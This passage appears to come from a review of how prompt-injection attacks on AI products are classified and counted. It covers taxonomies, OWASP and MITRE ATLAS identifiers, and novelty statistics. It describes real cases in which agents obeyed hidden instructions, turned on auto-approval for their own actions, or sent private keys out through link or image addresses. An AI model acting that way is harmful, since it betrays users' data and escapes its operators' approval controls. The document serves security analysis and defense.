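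### Thirteen disclosed incidents

Attacks on real products depend less on the habits of benchmark authors. Damianakis and Psounis broke down thirteen such attacks that researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026, and none used more than three of the six classes. Instruction manipulation appears in all thirteen, structural spoofing in five, and each of the other four classes in only one or two. The set is small and leans toward products connected to tools, but it suggests that an attack doesn't need to be elaborate to be damaging.

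The classes leave out much of what made these attacks work. In an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, the attacker hid a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. In an attack on GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a source-code comment made the agent turn on automatic approval for its own actions, which let the attacker run code. PIAtlas labels both attacks, in their original form, as instruction manipulation alone. But the first raises the question of how a browser agent should treat hidden page content, and the second raises the question of whether an agent should be able to change its own approval settings.

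CamoLeak, another attack on GitHub Copilot, depended even more on delivery. The attacker's comment on a proposed code change was invisible to human reviewers, and the attack sent out the stolen data one character at a time through image addresses. PIAtlas records the attack as an instruction and a forced output format. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that their classes don't show where most of the effort in an attack goes.

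Sorting the thirteen incidents by channel also gives roughly six groups: web pages, code repositories, uploaded files, email, chat channels, and text that enters through a link or address bar. These groups don't match the classes. The Copilot attack is constructed like the Comet attack but uses a different channel. It shares that channel with CamoLeak, which is constructed differently.

### Do similar constructions produce similar text?

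If the classes reflect something in the text itself, attacks built the same way should be similar even when a program compares them without the labels. Damianakis and Psounis tested this with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They replaced the specific request in each of the 4,663 templates with a placeholder and instructed the encoder to represent rhetorical strategy and ignore topic and task. An algorithm then grouped the templates into clusters using only the similarity of their lists. The number of clusters was set to 33 because this part of the data contains 33 techniques.

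They compared the clusters with the technique labels using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The clusters scored 0.51. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40, because each benchmark tends to reuse its own techniques. The encoder therefore detected some similarities in construction that a template's source doesn't explain. Without the special instruction, the encoder's clusters scored only 0.36, so similarity of meaning alone is a worse guide to construction than the benchmark a template came from.

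Leaving out Agent Security Bench, which repeats five constructions, cut the clusters' advantage over grouping by benchmark from 0.11 to 0.05. The clusters then scored 0.37 and grouping by benchmark scored 0.32.

Comparing pairs of templates gives a less favorable picture. Using a simplified map with ten clusters, Damianakis and Psounis counted how often two templates landed in the same one:

| Pair of templates | Identical technique sets | Different technique sets |
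|---|---|---|
| From the same benchmark | 98% | 39% |
| From different benchmarks | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The clusters separate constructions well within a benchmark, but they fail to group similar templates from different benchmarks. Templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques shared a cluster in 0.3% of pairs, compared with 15% of pairs drawn at random. The random figure is raised by pairs from the same benchmark, but even templates with different techniques shared a cluster more often than those with identical ones. For example, the encoder kept two of the larger clusters apart although both consist mostly of plain commands marked as important. One comes from Agent Security Bench and the other from two other benchmarks.

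Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the encoder, which also responds to vocabulary, grammar and topic. That is plausible, since two attacks can use the same mechanism in very different words. The result gives the classes little independent support, though it doesn't refute them. When PIAtlas treats two attacks from different benchmarks as the same kind, the evidence is still a person's or a model's judgment that both fit the same definition.

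### Other axes give other counts

PIAtlas sorts attacks by construction, while other schemes sort them differently. Wang and colleagues sort by how the attacker produced the text and find five kinds. Of the 37 attack papers they sort, 16 use manual templates, 3 use text written by a language model, and 4 use encodings or unusual file structures. The other 14 use automated searches, 6 with gradients, which require access to the model's internals, and 8 with genetic algorithms or sampling, which can work from the model's responses.

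This axis is useful for comparing attacks with the tests that developers run. Wang and colleagues found that evaluations of defenses still rely mainly on hand-written templates, although more than a third of the attack papers use optimization. The axis is less useful for describing the attacks, because the "manual template" group includes poisoned memories, hijacked teams of agents and backdoors planted in training data. The encoding group also fits the axis badly, since an encoding describes the finished text, which either a person or an algorithm could have produced.

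Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, sort by stage. In security, a kill chain is the sequence of steps in an intrusion. Theirs has seven:

1. initial access, by prompt injection;
2. privilege escalation, by jailbreaking;
3. reconnaissance;
4. persistence, by poisoning memory or retrieved documents;
5. command and control, in which the attacker directs the compromised system remotely;
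6. lateral movement to other systems or users;
7. actions on the objective, such as stealing data.

Attackers may skip or merge stages, and Brodt and colleagues call the chain "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". Still, it divides attacks in almost the opposite way to PIAtlas. Nearly all the constructions that PIAtlas sorts into six classes belong to the chain's first two stages, and PIAtlas deliberately leaves out what the last five stages describe.

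The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses another scheme in its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2. As Damianakis and Psounis summarize it, the report sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective and the capability needed. The four objectives are to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. The capabilities include sending queries, altering outside resources that the system reads, and controlling its training data.

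The meeting-notes email shows how much the choice matters. The table lists whether each scheme's main axis would separate five variations of the email from the original.

| Change to the original email | PIAtlas: construction | Wang and colleagues: production of the text | Brodt and colleagues: stage | NIST: objective and capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives as a calendar invitation | Same | Same | Same | Same |
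| It imitates a system notice | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| A language model writes the command | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| The agent saves it and acts in a later session | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| It asks the agent to delete the notes | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Each scheme divides these six emails into two kinds of attack, but each separates a different email from the rest. Combining all four axes would give five kinds. Only the calendar invitation is grouped with the original under all four, and a scheme that sorted by channel would separate it too. Wang and colleagues also record the attack surface, victim and goal as secondary features, so their full table makes more distinctions than their main categories.

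The axis of classification also affects whether attacks seem to have changed over time. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that early attacks involved three stages while recent ones involve five. In their abstract they count at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the number as fifteen or more. They conclude that prompt injection has developed into a new class of malware. But when classified by how they are constructed, the incidents of 2024 to 2026 keep using the same few mechanisms.

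Both descriptions can fit a single attack. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take over OpenClaw, an AI assistant. The page imitated the agent's own control markers and reasoning, which led it to run a script that planted lasting instructions from the attacker. In PIAtlas's terms, this attack combines instruction manipulation and structural spoofing, two of the most common classes. In the kill chain's terms, it also involves persistence and command and control, which the early prompt injections lacked.

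## What do OWASP and MITRE ATLAS mappings say about sameness?

Outside research, people usually label an attack with identifiers from one of three security lists. MITRE maintains one, and the other two come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software risks. A reader may assume that two incident reports labelled "LLM01" describe the same attack, but whether they do depends on what the lists classify.

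### What each list sorts

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks to software that contains a language model. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. SC Media lists the ten risks in order, starting with prompt injection (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02) and excessive agency (LLM03). The next four are supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, and misinformation. The last three are exposure of hidden context (LLM08), vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) and improper output handling (LLM10). The list mixes attacks with other kinds of risk. Prompt injection is something an attacker does, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and misinformation can occur without an attacker. Excessive agency is a design fault in which the model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

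OWASP's other list, for agents, dates from December 2025 and has ten risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce most of them with an example in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. EchoLeak illustrates ASI01, agent goal hijack, and an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini illustrates ASI06, memory and context poisoning. ASI10, rogue agents, again involves no attacker, since it covers agents that misbehave on their own. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP now applies the LLM list when the model is a component of an application and the agent list when the model is an actor with tools and memory.

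MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalog of attacks on AI systems, modeled on ATT&CK. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, or attacker goals, such as persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). Each tactic groups techniques, the behaviors that serve that goal. One technique can serve several goals. For instance, a jailbreak may help an attacker evade defenses or gain higher privileges.

MITRE ATLAS lists prompt injection as technique AML.T0051 and divides it into direct, indirect and triggered injection. In triggered injection, a user's action or a system event sets off the attack. The subtypes differ in how the text reaches the model and when it takes effect, but not in how the attacker words it. None of the three lists consistently groups attacks by the mechanism that makes a model comply.

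### One message, fifteen entries

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor disclosed an attack on Slack AI, which answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a user who keeps an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel. An attacker can post in the same workspace but can't see that channel, so they create a public channel with no other members and leave a message there.

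When the user asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both the user's note and the attacker's message. The model follows the attacker's instruction and answers with a fake error notice and a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the answer cited only the user's private channel as its source, which made the attack hard to trace.

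MITRE's record of this case, AML.CS0035, has eight steps, each with a different technique. These details come from *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, a copy of the record on the independent site PromptRiskDB. The table lists the record's tactics beside the OWASP entries whose definitions fit each stage.

| Stage of the attack | ATLAS tactic | OWASP list for LLM applications | OWASP list for agents |
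|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes an instruction and the text that will get it retrieved | Resource Development (two steps) | None | None |
| Slack adds the public message to its searchable store | Persistence | LLM09, vector and embedding weaknesses | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| The user's question retrieves the message, and the model obeys it | Execution | LLM01, prompt injection | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
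| The model puts the private key in its answer | Credential Access | LLM02, sensitive information disclosure | None |
| The user clicks the link | Exfiltration | LLM10, improper output handling | ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation |

The other two ATLAS steps come under Initial Access and AI Model Access. In total, one attack built around one message matches eight ATLAS techniques and seven OWASP risks.

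Some of the OWASP matches are closer than others. ASI06 is a clear match, since Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* includes poisoned document stores under it. LLM10 now covers software that automatically fetches outside resources named in a model's output, whereas the Slack attack needed a click. ASI09 covers agents that mislead people into approving something harmful, which fits the false error notice only loosely. A stricter analyst might drop LLM10 and ASI09, while a more generous one might add ASI03, under which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes agents that leak inherited access.

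PromptArmor also demonstrated a second version, in which Slack AI shows the user an ordinary phishing link and no key is stolen. The attacker again posts an instruction in an otherwise empty public channel, and the model again presents a login link. Only the request differs substantially, yet LLM02 and the Credential Access step no longer apply. Two attacks can therefore have different identifiers even when their delivery and construction are nearly identical.

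### Different constructions under the same identifiers

The reverse also happens. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called EchoLeak "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In all of them, injected instructions make a system look up private data and put it in a link's address. The Slack attack fits this description too. Every OWASP entry in the table except ASI09 also fits EchoLeak, and both attacks meet MITRE's definition of indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001).

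The two attacks are worded differently, however. The Slack message tells the model what to display. The EchoLeak email reads like a message to its human recipient, which helped it get past Microsoft's injection classifiers. A filter that recognizes commands to a model might therefore stop the first attack and miss the second. Blocking links to unknown outside addresses could stop both. The shared identifiers are a reasonable guide to whether link blocking would work on both attacks, but not to whether such a filter would.

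The same is true of the two injections that Ye and colleagues compared, one with forged reasoning and one without. Both would be classified as LLM01, ASI01 and AML.T0051.001. An incident report that gave only these identifiers would describe them identically, even though on most models one almost never worked and the other usually did.

MITRE's entry for jailbreaks, AML.T0054, lists nine common strategies, including role-play, fiction, encoded text, strict output formats and gradual escalation over several messages. Damianakis and Psounis would divide these among several of their six classes. The entry also covers algorithmically generated prompts, made either by automating manual strategies or by optimizing a string of tokens. Two jailbreaks can therefore share this identifier even if they differ in both their construction and the method used to find them.

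Two other ATLAS techniques each combine arguably different mechanisms. In *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the attacker places either false information or an injected instruction where an agent's tool will retrieve it. Choi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between data injection and ordinary injection. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers both changes to a tool's description and hidden logic in the tool itself. A false description has to influence the model, while hidden logic can run regardless of what the model has read.

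Two attacks share an identifier when they fit the same definition, which often means they have a common goal, route or target. They may still be constructed differently, and testing one may not reveal much about the other. Attacks get separate identifiers when a list's editors find some difference worth recording, but a reader has to check the definitions to find out whether the mechanisms differ.

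### What the growth of ATLAS counts

ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from autumn 2025, had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, released that November, and AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) reports 101 in the May 2026 data file. In August 2026 EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gave a total of 170.

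That last figure apparently includes sub-techniques, so the comparable figure for version 5.0.0 is 112. By that count, ATLAS grew by about half in less than a year. The total of 170 probably comes from a release before late July, when MITRE added two defensive measures that EC-Council's count seems to leave out.

Part of the growth reflects a change in how MITRE runs the catalog. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike that helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE also moved to monthly releases. Not all the new entries concern attacks on AI. One from April 2026 covers deepfake phishing, in which the attacker uses AI to deceive a person.

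The additions most relevant to agents came in version 5.0.0, when MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, on 14 techniques and sub-techniques. Several mention RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents for a model to use in its answer. Grouped by what each entry distinguishes, they look like this:

| New entries | What sets them apart | New mechanism? |
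|---|---|---|
| AI agent context poisoning; memory; thread | Where the attacker's text stays, and for how long | No |
| Modify AI agent configuration | Which file the attacker changes | No |
| RAG credential harvesting; credentials from AI agent configuration | Where the attacker finds passwords and keys | No |
| Discover AI agent configuration; embedded knowledge; tool definitions; activation triggers | What the attacker learns about the agent | No |
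| Data from AI services; RAG databases; AI agent tools | Where the attacker gets data | No |
| Exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | How the data leaves | Arguably |

The first row is the clearest case of a new location. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* explains that an attacker can poison an agent's context just by prompting the model. In MITRE's *Memory*, the attacker uses direct or indirect prompt injection to add false memories that carry over into later sessions. MITRE's *Thread* describes the same two routes, but the effect lasts only for the rest of one conversation. Of the five parameters, these entries record delivery and persistence.

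The last row is the strongest candidate for a new mechanism. The agent sends the data out with a tool it is allowed to use, for example by writing an email or updating a customer record. This differs from older ways of stealing data because the attacker doesn't need to install any software. But the plain meeting-notes attack sends data out the same way, and the entry doesn't describe a new way to make the model comply. MITRE's own list for the release has a fifteenth agent-related addition, triggered prompt injection, which is mostly about timing.

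A new location can still deserve a separate entry. MITRE's advice on protecting memory includes controlling who can write to it, recording where each update came from and keeping clean versions to restore. MITRE adds that filtering out malicious prompts does not replace these controls. Memory poisoning and ordinary injection exploit the same property of the model but need partly different defenses, so they pass the first test of sameness and partly fail the third. A separate entry for memory is consistent with MITRE's rule for ATT&CK, which allows a new technique when defenders have to counter it differently.

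Some attacks need two MITRE ATLAS labels. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button sends the instructions to the user's AI assistant, telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft labels this attack AML.T0051 (prompt injection) for the way the instructions reach the assistant and AML.T0080 (context poisoning) for their storage in its memory.

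### Maturity measures use, not novelty

Version 5.0.0 also gave every technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. The levels help security teams decide what to worry about first, and users can now filter by them on the ATLAS website.

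In the July 2026 ATLAS data, direct prompt injection is rated "realized", while indirect and triggered injection are rated only "demonstrated". Many indirect attacks on commercial products are public, but researchers carried out many of them, including the one on Slack AI, to show that they were possible. The "Summarize with AI" buttons look more like real use, though MITRE would have to decide whether a company promoting itself is a threat actor and whether a link that fills in the user's prompt is an indirect route.

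Maturity levels can't show whether an attack is new. A familiar construction may have no known criminal use, and a new one could appear in a real incident before any researcher describes it. Each level also applies to an entire entry, so it can't show which constructions attackers have used. Prompt injection is rated "realized" even though two of its three sub-techniques are not.

The levels can also lag behind the evidence. MITRE rates deepfake phishing as only feasible, but the same entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup.

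### OWASP's incident study

The 2026 edition of OWASP's list for LLM applications defines prompt injection more broadly. According to Invicti, the prompt injection entry, LLM01, now covers cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in images, audio or video. It also covers injections that persist in memory and the wider damage possible when the model is an agent.

OWASP made memory and context poisoning a separate risk in one of its lists. Eight months later, its other list treated persistence in memory as part of prompt injection. MITRE also has a separate entry. Each choice suits its list, but someone counting kinds of attack would get a different total from each.

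The new edition was also the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 (86%) of which had enough detail. A vote by practitioners still counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter.

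Practitioners voted prompt injection first, and it stayed first, though incident data alone would have put it outside the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026).

Invicti's conclusion that low incident counts mean the defenses are working is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they leave out both the attacks that a defense stopped and the attacks that nobody reported. The Slack case shows how an attack can be missing from a vulnerability database. After two rounds of questions, Slack told PromptArmor that it considered the evidence insufficient, and PromptRiskDB links the case to no CVE, an entry in the main public catalog of software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak, which had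 very similar effects, does have a CVE.

Overlap between the categories may also have lowered the count of injections. An injection that leads to a leak fits both LLM01 and LLM02. If a classifier assigned such a record only to LLM02 because the leak was more visible, the injection would not be counted.

Misinformation had the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, and it finished seventh. Misinformation can occur without an attacker, so its high incident count does not mean that some other attack is more common than prompt injection. The study helps OWASP prioritize different kinds of problems, but it was not designed to measure how varied attacks are.

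### Why the overlap is useful

The lists can still serve their purpose. Sotiropoulos and colleagues wanted a "shared language" for people who secure agents, which doesn't require categories that never overlap. The consultancy Thoughtworks makes a similar case in its piece *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). In its experience, teams without a common vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise.

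Common identifiers also help with incident reporting. A security team that labels an attack AML.T0051.001 can look up other cases of indirect injection and the defenses that MITRE recommends. One of these defenses, restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted data enters its context, applies to many different injections. For this purpose, a broad category is better than a separate entry for every new way of wording an injection.

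Overlap between categories can help assign responsibility. In the Slack case, LLM09 is the responsibility of whoever decides which channels the assistant searches, LLM10 of whoever decides how its answers display links, and LLM01 of whoever chose and configured the model. These may be three different teams. If a company had to pick one category, it might fix only one of the three weaknesses.

An appendix to the 2026 edition of OWASP's list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's own list for agents. The appendix names the exact version of each framework, which matters because ATLAS changes every month. In September, OWASP (2026) also announced a broader crosswalk that connects its guidance to established security and compliance frameworks. These mappings help an organization translate its records from one vocabulary to another. Unlike Damianakis and Psounis's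 crosswalk, they don't test whether two categories contain the same constructions. To compare attacks, a researcher would need incident reports that describe the construction and the request as well as give the identifiers.

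## How much of the attack literature is counted as new?

Security lists sort attacks into categories but don't record which papers introduced them. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) gathered that information from 932 papers, while earlier surveys covered 50 to 150. The researchers, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built their list mainly to find out which attacks public benchmarks don't test.

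### How 932 papers became 1,133 new attacks

The papers appeared between 2023 and April 2026 and come from a database maintained by promptfoo, the maker of the red-team tool. The count covers attacks on models in use, so it leaves out poisoned training data but includes poisoned agent memory. Iyer and colleagues produced it in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and listed every specific attack it described. This gave 6,366 mentions in 863 papers, and the other 69 papers had none.
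2. **Novelty label.** For each mention, the model recorded whether the paper presented the attack as its own contribution or took it from earlier work.
3. **Merging.** Software standardized the names and joined aliases, using more than 50 groups of variant names that the researchers had put together by hand. This left 2,521 distinct attacks.
4. **Correction.** Cross-checks flagged 76 doubtful novelty labels, for example where several papers claimed the same attack. The researchers reviewed them all and removed 33, which left 1,133 attacks marked as new.

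The novelty label therefore records how a paper presents its attack. Nobody compared the mechanisms of the 1,133 attacks with earlier work. Iyer and colleagues call the number an upper bound because they can't detect a false claim in one paper unless another source contradicts it. Of the 33 labels they removed, 15 belonged to general categories, nine were duplicates within a paper and four were name collisions. Only five were uncredited rediscoveries, but the cross-checks would probably miss a rediscovery under a different name.

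To test the extraction more directly, the researchers had an expert read 13 of the papers. All 76 attacks the model had extracted from them were real, but it had missed nine others. All nine were lesser-known attacks, which the papers described in as much detail as the famous ones.

The upper bound also applies only to this collection. Another survey cites 26 attack papers that fit the database's scope, but the database includes only eight of them. If the paper that introduced an attack is missing, the attack appears only as a citation and doesn't count as new. So 1,133 is probably higher than the number of new mechanisms but lower than the number of attacks that researchers have presented as new.

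### What the one-fifth figure measures

Iyer and colleagues conclude that "approximately one-fifth of newly reported attacks genuinely extend the taxonomy". Their appendix shows where this comes from: 1,173 of the 6,366 mentions, or 18.4%, were claims of a new attack. (The 1,173 is slightly higher than 1,133 because it counts claims before merging.)

The 18% figure is only the share of attack mentions in which a paper presents the attack as its own. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four older ones adds five mentions, so its novelty rate is 20% even if its own attack is completely original.

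As a share of distinct attacks, the figure is 45% (1,133 of 2,521). The same change of denominator affects every category:

| Category | New, as a share of mentions | New, as a share of distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 22% | 47% |
| Prompt injection | 31% | 55% |
| Information disclosure | 40% | 48% |
| Manipulating how the model generates text | 41% | 55% |
| Service disruption | 34% | 45% |
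| Methods for generating attacks | 11% | 55% |

The 148 new prompt injection attacks are 31% of the category's 472 mentions and 55% of its 267 distinct attacks. The new attacks in all six categories add up to 1,166, which is 33 more than the final count, so Iyer and colleagues probably compiled these figures before removing the 33 labels. Even if all 33 were prompt injections, 43% of the distinct attacks in that category would still be marked as new.

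The conclusions also depend on whether the share of new attacks is calculated from all mentions or from distinct attacks. For attack-generation methods, the share by mentions is 11%, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that researchers there have moved from discovery to refinement. But when each distinct attack is counted once, that category has one of the highest shares of new entries. The share by mentions is low largely because so many papers cite the same few famous methods.

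The share of mentions counted as new fell from 27% in late 2023 to 15% in late 2024, then rose to 20% in early 2026. The number of new attacks claimed per paper changed less, staying between 1.2 and 1.6 in every half-year. This stability would be expected if most attack papers present something as their own, whether or not the field is running out of ideas.

The 45% figure partly measures how complete the database is, and it is not the share of attacks that are original. Somebody introduced every attack, so the remaining 55% must be mostly attacks that first appeared outside the collection, in missing papers or blog posts, along with names that the software failed to merge.

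Neither percentage measures how many attacks extend the taxonomy. At most 401 attacks, or 35% of the 1,133, can have been the first in their category, because only 401 of the 507 lowest-level categories contain an attack from the papers. A further 161 attacks fitted no category, including 41 that their papers presented as new, but Iyer and colleagues reviewed them and found no new type of attack. This is weaker evidence that the attacks are alike than it sounds, because they had built the taxonomy partly from the same papers.

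### How merging changes the count

The most cited attack in the collection is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that defeats its safety training. It appears under 29 names in 376 papers. AutoDAN, another automated method, appears under 11 names in 259 papers.

If different names for the same attack were not merged, GCG alone would count as 29 attacks. Most of the extra names come from papers that cite GCG as earlier work, so they would increase the total without adding new attacks, and the share marked as new would fall. When two papers claim the same idea under different names, failing to merge them raises that share, because both claims count as new.

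Merging too many attacks can hide real differences. For example, two separate methods are called AutoDAN. The one that Iyer and colleagues cite improves existing jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, while *AutoDAN* (2023) uses gradients to write readable prompts from scratch. The merging rules are meant to separate such pairs, but Iyer and colleagues don't report whether they separated this one. They also count GCG and the "adversarial suffix" it produces as two attacks. This keeps search methods separate from constructions, but one paper can then add two attacks to the count with a single idea.

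The taxonomy's categories are uneven too. Sixty of them are catch-alls that each contain at least ten distinct attacks. The largest, for adversarial changes to images, has 126. The GCG category has 67, of which 27 are marked as new. Iyer and colleagues suggest dividing it by details of the search, such as whether the search changes several tokens at once, but someone who regards those details as settings of one method could count all 67 attacks as one.

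The 47 categories for prompt injection mostly separate attacks by how they are delivered. Fifteen concern the source of the data, 19 concern agents and their tools, and others cover images and delayed attacks. An attack that reuses old wording can therefore get its own category if it arrives by a new route. For example, injection through a calendar invitation is one of the 106 empty categories, which the researchers added by reasoning about possible threats. The first paper in this collection to send the meeting-notes command that way would be the only paper in that category.

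Sorting at this level is also unreliable. Two experts who classified the same 115 attacks chose the same category for 70% of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 attacks, its categories matched Gemini's for 63%.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also compares attacks, by rebuilding 30 published jailbreaks in common software. It describes each by one of four search strategies and one of five "carriers", or ways of packaging the request, which are close to the parameters of search method and construction. On average, 82.5% of the code for each attack was shared. The shared code handles jobs such as formatting messages and keeping logs, so this figure doesn't measure how similar the attacks are. The attack itself may be a few lines in the remainder, and Fang and colleagues warn that small changes there can greatly alter how well it works.

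### Why papers may overstate novelty

Most of the evidence that novelty is overstated is indirect, and the clearest of it concerns what reviewers look for. For *Flawed, but like democracy we don't have a better system*, Soneji, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 21 reviewers for leading security conferences in 2019 and 2020. Asked how they evaluate papers, 19 mentioned novelty and only nine mentioned correctness. The reviewers had no common definition of novelty. One looked for a new method, a new attack or something previously unknown. Another counted anything not yet published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, so a technique that bloggers had been discussing for years would still qualify as new.

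Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that attack papers are held to a lower standard than defense papers. Applying a known technique to a new target can count as a contribution, whereas a new defense has to hold up against attackers who adapt to it. Among papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security, Zhang found 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers from security venues, but 332 and 297 from AI venues. The imbalance is consistent with Zhang's explanation but doesn't test it, and it doesn't show how many of the attack papers repeat older techniques.

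Companies have a different incentive, publicity. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notes in *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* that a brand name draws more attention to a vulnerability without making it technically more dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot* quotes CERT/CC researcher Leigh Metcalf as saying that discoverers often use sensational names to make their work more visible.

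People dispute whether the attack named EchoLeak was new. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, announced it for Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, as a "new exploitation technique" called LLM Scope Violation. Willison, as noted earlier, called it a variant of known attacks. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe a chain of several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's injection classifier and another that got around its removal of links. Ravia and Willison can both be right, because the chain that defeated Copilot's particular protections appears to have been new, but it used a known method of smuggling private data out in a web address.

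Weak citation could also make old attacks look new. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of their records of where attacks came from and found 72 correct, 14 ambiguous and 14 wrong. Some of the wrong records credited the first academic paper on a technique that people had already been sharing informally. Others were software errors, so the 14% does not measure how carefully researchers cite.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one of nine methodological flaws, and the papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the flaws present. Exaggerated novelty was not among the nine, but one of them, failing to identify a model's exact version, is still relevant. *Chasing Shadows* showed that a model's version can change how well it resists jailbreaks, so a small gain over an older attack could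 come from testing a different version.

### What "new class" means for Agent Skills

Some papers claim novelty more loosely in their titles than in their text. In October 2025, soon after Anthropic introduced skill files for its agents, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) showed how an attacker could misuse these files in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They added an instruction to Anthropic's published skill for editing presentations, telling the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server.

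The coding agent Claude Code asked for permission to run commands while editing the slides. The testers chose the option not to be asked again, and that approval usually also covered the upload. In the web version of Claude, network restrictions blocked the upload, so the testers changed the attack to make Claude give the user a link whose address contained a password from the slides, much as in the Slack AI case.

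The skill-file attack differs from the meeting-notes email mainly in how the attacker's text arrives and how long it lasts. The text is in a skill file and takes effect whenever the agent uses that skill, but it is still a handwritten instruction to send private data out.

Schmotz and colleagues use the phrase "new class" only in their title. In the text, they call prompt injection a long-standing problem that skills make particularly easy to exploit. Their main reason is that every line of a skill is already an instruction. A defense that looks for instructions hidden in data can catch a command in an email, but a skill file contains no data to separate from the instructions.

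*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) makes the claim more precise by describing a conflict between two instructions, whereas ordinary injection sets an instruction against data. An instruction to back up files to a certain server may be company policy or theft, depending on what the organization has authorized. To test this, the researchers gave agents the same instruction with a policy that either allowed or prohibited it.

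This is a reasonable case for a separate class by the third test of sameness, since a whole family of defenses stops working. The case is weaker by the first test. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) lists the attack under prompt injection, while noting that skills define no separation between instructions and data. Some defenses also carry over. The network restriction that blocked the upload would also have blocked it if the order had come from an email. "New class" is accurate if it refers to where the text arrives and which defenses that rules out, but not if it means a new way of making the model comply. The attack would probably count as new either way under the labeling rule of Iyer and colleagues, which doesn't distinguish between these meanings.

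### Known techniques on deployed products

An attack can be useful to report without being a new technique. Even the ICLR blog post *do not write jailbreak papers*, which complains that most jailbreak papers look the same, encourages researchers to examine new threats in new production systems and to break defenses whose developers claim they are robust. It advises against inventing another fictional scenario or encoding, since everyone knows that these can work. It also reports colleagues' reply that incremental work trains people and builds knowledge that may lead to something more important.

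Such reports have practical value, as those on data theft through web addresses show. EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack both used this method. Willison lists 14 products in which researchers found this weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT and later including Google Bard, Slack and Grok. He says the vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left.

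The technique had been public since the first of those reports, yet companies kept releasing products vulnerable to it. A general description was evidently not enough, and each vendor needed to know that its own product was exposed. The same technique exploits all 14 vulnerabilities, so a count of new techniques should include at most the first report. A list of products that needed fixing should still cover all 14.

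## Do attacks that succeed share strategies?

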